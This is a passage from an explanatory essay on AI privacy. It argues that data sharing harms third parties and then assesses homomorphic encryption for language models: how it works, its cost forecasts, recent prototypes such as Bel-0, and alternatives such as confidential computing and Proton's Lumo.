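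Cegłowski writes about "ambient privacy", the value of leaving everyday life unmonitored. One person can't protect it alone, just as giving up a car doesn't free anyone from an economy that runs on oil. He argues that it took regulation to stop the Cuyahoga River in Ohio from catching fire, and that shoppers could not have done it by studying each company's environmental policy. He thinks telling people they own their data and should decide what to do with it leaves them as powerless as those shoppers.

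To test the comparison, suppose the host of Hindi's dinner party values voice control at €5 for the evening and doesn't mind who hears the conversation. Each of the ten guests would pay €1 to keep their voice out of the cloud. The host switches the speaker on and gains €5, while the guests lose €10 between them. Suppose also that an equally good speaker with on-device processing costs €3 more per evening. The host won't buy it, although the guests value their privacy at €10.

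Economists call this an externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction. The MIT students who gave away their friends' email addresses for pizza imposed one. So does the assistant that Hindi described to Wamda, because the emails and chats it reads contain other people's words. DNA may be the clearest case, since a DNA test also reveals a good deal about the person's siblings. Hindi, who worked on DNA for his doctorate, told Around The Coin that he would argue it is "not that private", but he didn't say why.

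Externalities also give people less reason to refuse. Someone who won't own a smart speaker is still overheard at the homes of friends who have one, so going without protects them less as more friends buy one. The economist Daron Acemoglu and his co-authors model a similar effect in *Too Much Data*. If Anna's data already reveals a lot about Ben, he has less to protect and will accept a lower price for his own data. Widespread use of AI therefore doesn't prove that people are happy with what happens to their data.

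The comparison has limits. Smoke damages lungs whether or not anyone minds it, but a recording that nobody plays may do no harm. Recordings can also benefit outsiders, for example by helping a company build speech recognition that works for more accents. Ten dinner guests can ask their host to unplug the speaker, but it is much harder for the hundreds of people whose messages are in someone else's inbox to stop an assistant from reading them. The case for regulation is therefore stronger for the email assistant than for the speaker.

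Individual consent is a poor remedy when the harm falls on others. The host's consent doesn't protect the guests, and asking all of them for theirs is the nightmare Hindi described. A rule for manufacturers, such as requiring on-device processing wherever it works well enough, would protect everyone in the room without asking for their consent.

The same reasoning counts against his claim that the market will demand privacy. His evidence in 2016 was that people paid for password managers and private messaging. But a password manager protects its buyer's secrets, so its success is weak evidence that people will pay to protect their guests or the friends who email them. Wamda summarized his position then as a belief that protecting data depends on the goodwill of product makers. That goodwill is unreliable when the loss of privacy harms neither the maker nor the customer.

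The law can change this by making the company pay. Hindi told Bankless that data is "toxic for a company" because it is a liability, and the GDPR's fines are part of the reason. The fines may also help explain why so many firms that considered AI but held off cited data protection. Such firms might buy privacy technology to satisfy a regulator even if no customer asked for it, but they would have less reason to if the EU relaxed its rules.

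## Can AI run on encrypted data at a price anyone would pay?

On 30 November 2026 the Belgian start-up Belfort released Bel-0, a chatbot that works on encrypted questions and writes two tokens (roughly two short words) per second, as De Poorter announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (2026). So AI can now run on encrypted data, but by a rough estimate it costs thousands of times more than running the same model normally.

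### How a chatbot can answer a question it can't read

In Zama's *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM*, an April 2023 post, Hindi described four steps for a private chatbot, much like those of HTTPZ. The user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it to the provider's server, which runs a large language model (LLM) on it without decrypting it, and the device decrypts the answer.

A toy example shows how the third step can work. Suppose a user's secret key is 997. To encrypt the number 3, she multiplies it by ten, adds a small random error of 1, and then adds a random multiple of her key, 47 × 997. The result is 46,890. She encrypts 4 the same way, with an error of 2 and 82 × 997, and gets 81,796. A server without the key adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 128,686. The user divides that by 997, keeps the remainder, 73, rounds it to 70, and divides by ten to get the answer, 7.

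The random errors make it hard to work out the key from many encrypted numbers, but they also add up. In the example the error has already grown to 3, and at 5 the rounding can give the wrong answer. Multiplication makes errors grow much faster than addition does. Real schemes use far larger numbers and harder mathematics but have the same problem.

The server therefore has to refresh encrypted values before the errors grow too large, a step called bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure using an encrypted copy of the user's key, which reduces the error without changing or revealing the value. Zama's kind of FHE uses programmable bootstrapping (PBS), which also applies a function to the value during the refresh. Neural networks need such functions between their layers.

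Much of the research on encrypted language models uses another scheme, CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted value and gives approximate results. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which the server can do 13 multiplications in a row before it has to bootstrap. Each bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, which is about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

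CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers around, so researchers have to approximate everything else. For example, language models use the exponential function, e^x, to calculate how much weight to give each earlier word. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) gives a common approximation, (1 + x/128)^128, which the server can compute by starting with 1 + x/128 and squaring seven times.

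Kun (2026), who works on Google's fully homomorphic encryption software, writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that the computer running the program never gets "even a single bit of information" about the data unless someone breaks the cryptography. But the encryption protects only the contents of the conversation, so the provider can still see, for example, how long the prompt is.

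FHE also doesn't make a model's answers true or safe. A model that invents a court case will still do so under encryption, and a provider that can't read conversations will struggle to notice someone using its model to plan a cyberattack. The user also has to trust the server to run the right program. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an open-source system that runs Meta's Llama 3 on encrypted prompts, assume that the server may try to learn what the prompts contain but will run the agreed program. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model than the one it sold, and encryption alone wouldn't reveal the switch.

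### The $5,000 token

In the April 2023 post, Hindi estimated what an encrypted chatbot would cost. An average-sized LLM would need up to 1 billion PBS to produce one token. A modern processor could do about 200 PBS per second, and each second cost $0.001. One token would therefore take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, on a single processor and cost $5,000. Hindi thought a token should cost no more than $0.01, so the technology had to become 500,000 times cheaper.

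Hindi expected the improvement to come from three places. Compressing the models would make them at least 2 times faster, and better cryptography would add at least another factor of 5 within five years. The largest gain would come from custom chips, with a first generation 1,000 times faster in 2025 and a second generation up to 10,000 times faster. He concluded that about five of these chips could run an encrypted LLM.

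Together, the gains give a 100,000-fold speedup, which is a fifth of what Hindi needed. The five chips were supposed to make up the difference, but they don't lower the cost. Each token still takes 50 seconds of machine time. Five chips sharing the work would finish in 10 seconds, but the customer would pay for all five. If a chip costs as much per second as the original processor, the token costs $0.05, five times Hindi's limit. Producing one token per second would take 50 chips.

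Even the limit of $0.01 per token was generous, since it comes to $10,000 per million tokens, or $5 for a 500-token answer. When Hindi wrote the post, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, then its best model, and models of that quality have become much cheaper since. Few people would pay over 160 times the price of GPT-4 for privacy, although a law firm with one very sensitive question might.

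### How the forecasts turned out

Hindi made his boldest forecast in his Zama essay on why people shouldn't care about privacy. In the version updated in November 2023, he wrote that FHE had gone from a million times slower than ordinary computing to between 1,000 and 10,000 times slower, and was on track to be less than 10 times slower by 2025. The forecast was badly wrong. In March 2026, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum still put the slowdown at thousands or even tens of thousands of times on ordinary chips, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to keep prompts private, puts it at 10,000 to 100,000 times for full language models.

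The forecast depended on chips that didn't arrive in time. Paillier, Zama's chief technology officer, said in TechRadar's *This company believes to have the solution to ChatGPT privacy problems* that companies would be selling FHE accelerators by 2025. But in February 2026 the chip company Niobium (2026) was still preparing to manufacture what it expected to be the first commercially viable accelerator.

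Intel demonstrated its own FHE chip, Heracles, that same month. It ran the mathematical operations behind FHE 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor, according to Tom's Hardware. So Hindi was roughly right about how fast the chips would be, but wrong about when people could buy them. Intel has given no date for selling Heracles, and Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls it a proof of concept, partly because few people run FHE programs that it could speed up.

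Hindi's other forecast, from April 2023, was that end-to-end encrypted AI would exist within five years. If he meant only a working chatbot, Bel-0 fulfils the forecast about 16 months early. But he also expected encrypted AI to end worries about privacy, and Bel-0 is far from doing that. Belfort invites visitors to its demo to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud", but then warns them not to submit real sensitive data because it is a research preview.

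### Encrypted language models in 2026

Bel-0 is a big advance on earlier academic work. At a machine-learning conference in July 2025, de Castro, Escudero and colleagues presented *EncryptedLLM*, which ran GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on encrypted text. It ran over 200 times faster on a graphics chip (GPU) than on an ordinary processor. But they measured a single forward pass, or one run of the model over some text.

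Lim and colleagues list similar results for BERT-Base, a 2018 model that analyses text but doesn't generate it. One system took 602 seconds to run the model once. A second cut this to 344 seconds by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones and retraining it, and a third took 101 seconds without those changes. Lim and colleagues still judged the field "far from practical deployment".

Writing text is harder than reading it because the model has to run again for every new token. The server could send each result back to the user's device, which would decrypt it, pick the next token and return it encrypted. Kanpak and Unat calculated that this exchange would save the server only 2.2% of its work per token, and that a user would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to get 16 tokens from GPT-2.

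Kanpak and Unat's own system runs the whole token-generation loop on the server. Because each chosen token stays encrypted, the server has to process the model's entire vocabulary each time. They sped this up by storing encrypted results from earlier tokens and skipping work that could not affect the answer. Together with other improvements, this cut the number of bootstraps per token from 11,751 to 1,072, and the time from 4,715 seconds to 544. Bootstrapping still accounts for about three quarters of that time.

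| System | Model | Hardware | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | One H100 | One pass over 128 tokens | 366 seconds |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | One H100 | Writing one token | 544 seconds, after 4,630 seconds to read the prompt |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Eight B200s | Writing one token | 0.5 seconds |

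Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and having more of them generally makes a model better but slower. Bel-0's model has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, yet it writes a token about a thousand times faster. Its eight B200s are newer and more powerful than the H100, but they can't explain most of the difference in speed. De Poorter says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

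Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that Bel-0 runs its whole model under encryption, including the choice of the next token, and is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot. That figure understates the cost of encryption because it only compares how long one user waits. A normal chatbot also needs fewer chips for a model this small, and each chip can serve many users at once.

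If each B200 rents for $5 an hour, Bel-0's eight cost $40 an hour. If they serve one user at a time, they produce 7,200 tokens in that hour, at roughly $0.0056 each. That is within Hindi's limit of $0.01 per token, and it would be at any rent below $9 an hour per chip. But it comes to about $5,600 per million tokens, and hosting companies have sold ordinary access to the same model for less than $1 per million.

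Belfort reached this price on the kind of GPUs that run ordinary AI, while Hindi had expected most of the gain to come from custom chips. It also used CKKS, which gives approximate answers, instead of Zama's kind of FHE. In 2024 Hindi complained that older FHE technology gave only approximate answers, so that 2 times 2 might come out as 3.8 or 4.2. He called that acceptable for many purposes but not for medicine or for moving a million dollars. It seems acceptable for language models, since Lim and colleagues report that the approximations barely affect accuracy.

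### Why Zama turned to blockchain

Zama originally aimed mostly at AI. The engineer who leads its GPU team told TechRound that language models "changed the game" because they needed so much computing power even without encryption. Meanwhile, the company realised its technology was already fast enough for blockchains.

Hindi gave the same explanation in July 2024, when Wendy interviewed him for *Exclusive Interview with Zama CEO* (2024). He said FHE could now run an LLM, which had been impossible before, but it took a day to produce one token. He thought LLMs needed a further speedup of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Even a 10,000-fold speedup would leave a wait of almost 9 seconds per token, which is very slow for a chatbot.

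Blockchains were a much easier target because they are already slow and expensive, and the programs on them are simple. A payment takes little more than checking a balance, subtracting from one account and adding to another. Hindi told Circle in November 2024 that FHE could have handled about one transfer every 10 seconds when Zama started, and could now handle 20 per second. In January 2026 he told Around The Coin that Zama would reach 1,000 per second by the end of the year, and that a chip it was designing could reach 100,000.

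In 2024 Hindi presented blockchain as a use for FHE until the chips for AI arrived. By 2026 he was saying that AI customers didn't want FHE anyway, but Belfort's early business is a small sign that some do. According to Faisal, Belfort says that Google is its first customer and that it also works with LG, Swift and NATO. These organisations may want encrypted computing for something other than chatbots, though.

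### Cheaper ways to keep prompts private

The simplest alternative is on-device processing, which Hindi sold at Snips and which fully meets his standard. But Lim and colleagues point out that the user needs a powerful enough device and that developers have to release their models for download, and many don't.

Neither drawback applies to Bel-0's model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, and a compressed version runs on a good laptop, usually much faster than two tokens per second. For now, a user who runs it on a laptop gets the same privacy as with Bel-0, a faster answer and a much smaller bill. Encryption becomes useful for models that are too large for a laptop or that their owners keep secret, but those are also the hardest to encrypt. If the time per token grew only in proportion to size, a model with 400 billion parameters would take 25 seconds per token on Bel-0's hardware.

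Confidential computing can handle such models today. The server decrypts the prompt inside a sealed area of a chip that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Lim and colleagues say that companies have adopted this approach because it is relatively easy to deploy, but that customers have to trust the hardware.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, works on a similar principle. Apple designed its servers to delete each request after answering it, and publishes their software so that outsiders can inspect it. The iPhone won't send data to a server running anything else. This is a much stronger guarantee than a privacy policy. Still, a commenter in the forum thread *Introducing Lumo, the AI where every conversation is confidential* dismissed the system as a "monumentally technically complex pinky promise", and Apple does make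 the chips, the servers and the phone that checks them.

Hindi doesn't think much of confidential computing either. He told Around The Coin that attackers had "completely broken" it, and that Intel itself had advised against using it for blockchains. In 2025, researchers did extract secrets from chips that use it, but they needed physical access to the server. That is a serious weakness on a blockchain, where a stranger may be running the server at home. It matters less in a large data centre, where a remote hacker can't touch the machine. But the data centre's owner can, so confidential computing falls short of Hindi's standard, which is meant to keep the provider out as well.

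The Swiss privacy company Proton chose weaker protection for its AI assistant, Lumo. Proton says that it would ideally use homomorphic encryption, but that experiments had taken more than a day to produce a response and it couldn't "sit and wait". Lumo therefore encrypts each message on its way to the server, which decrypts it, answers it and keeps no log. Proton stores past conversations in a form that only the user can decrypt. But the server has no memory, so the user's device must resend the whole conversation with every new message, and the server reads all of it.

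Lumo's users therefore depend on Proton's promise not to look at or keep what its servers decrypt, the kind of promise Hindi wants to make unnecessary. A customer made a similar complaint on Proton's feedback site, in *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*. The customer agreed that homomorphic encryption was too slow but called Proton's reasoning a "false dichotomy", because confidential computing was already available and a competitor was using it.

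For most people, one of these cheaper options will be private enough. FHE is worth its price only to a customer who can't trust the server's owner and needs a model that won't run on their own machines. A defence ministry using a foreign company's model might qualify, and so might a bank planning a confidential takeover. Either could probably pay $5 for an answer, but would want a much better model than the one Belfort can encrypt today.
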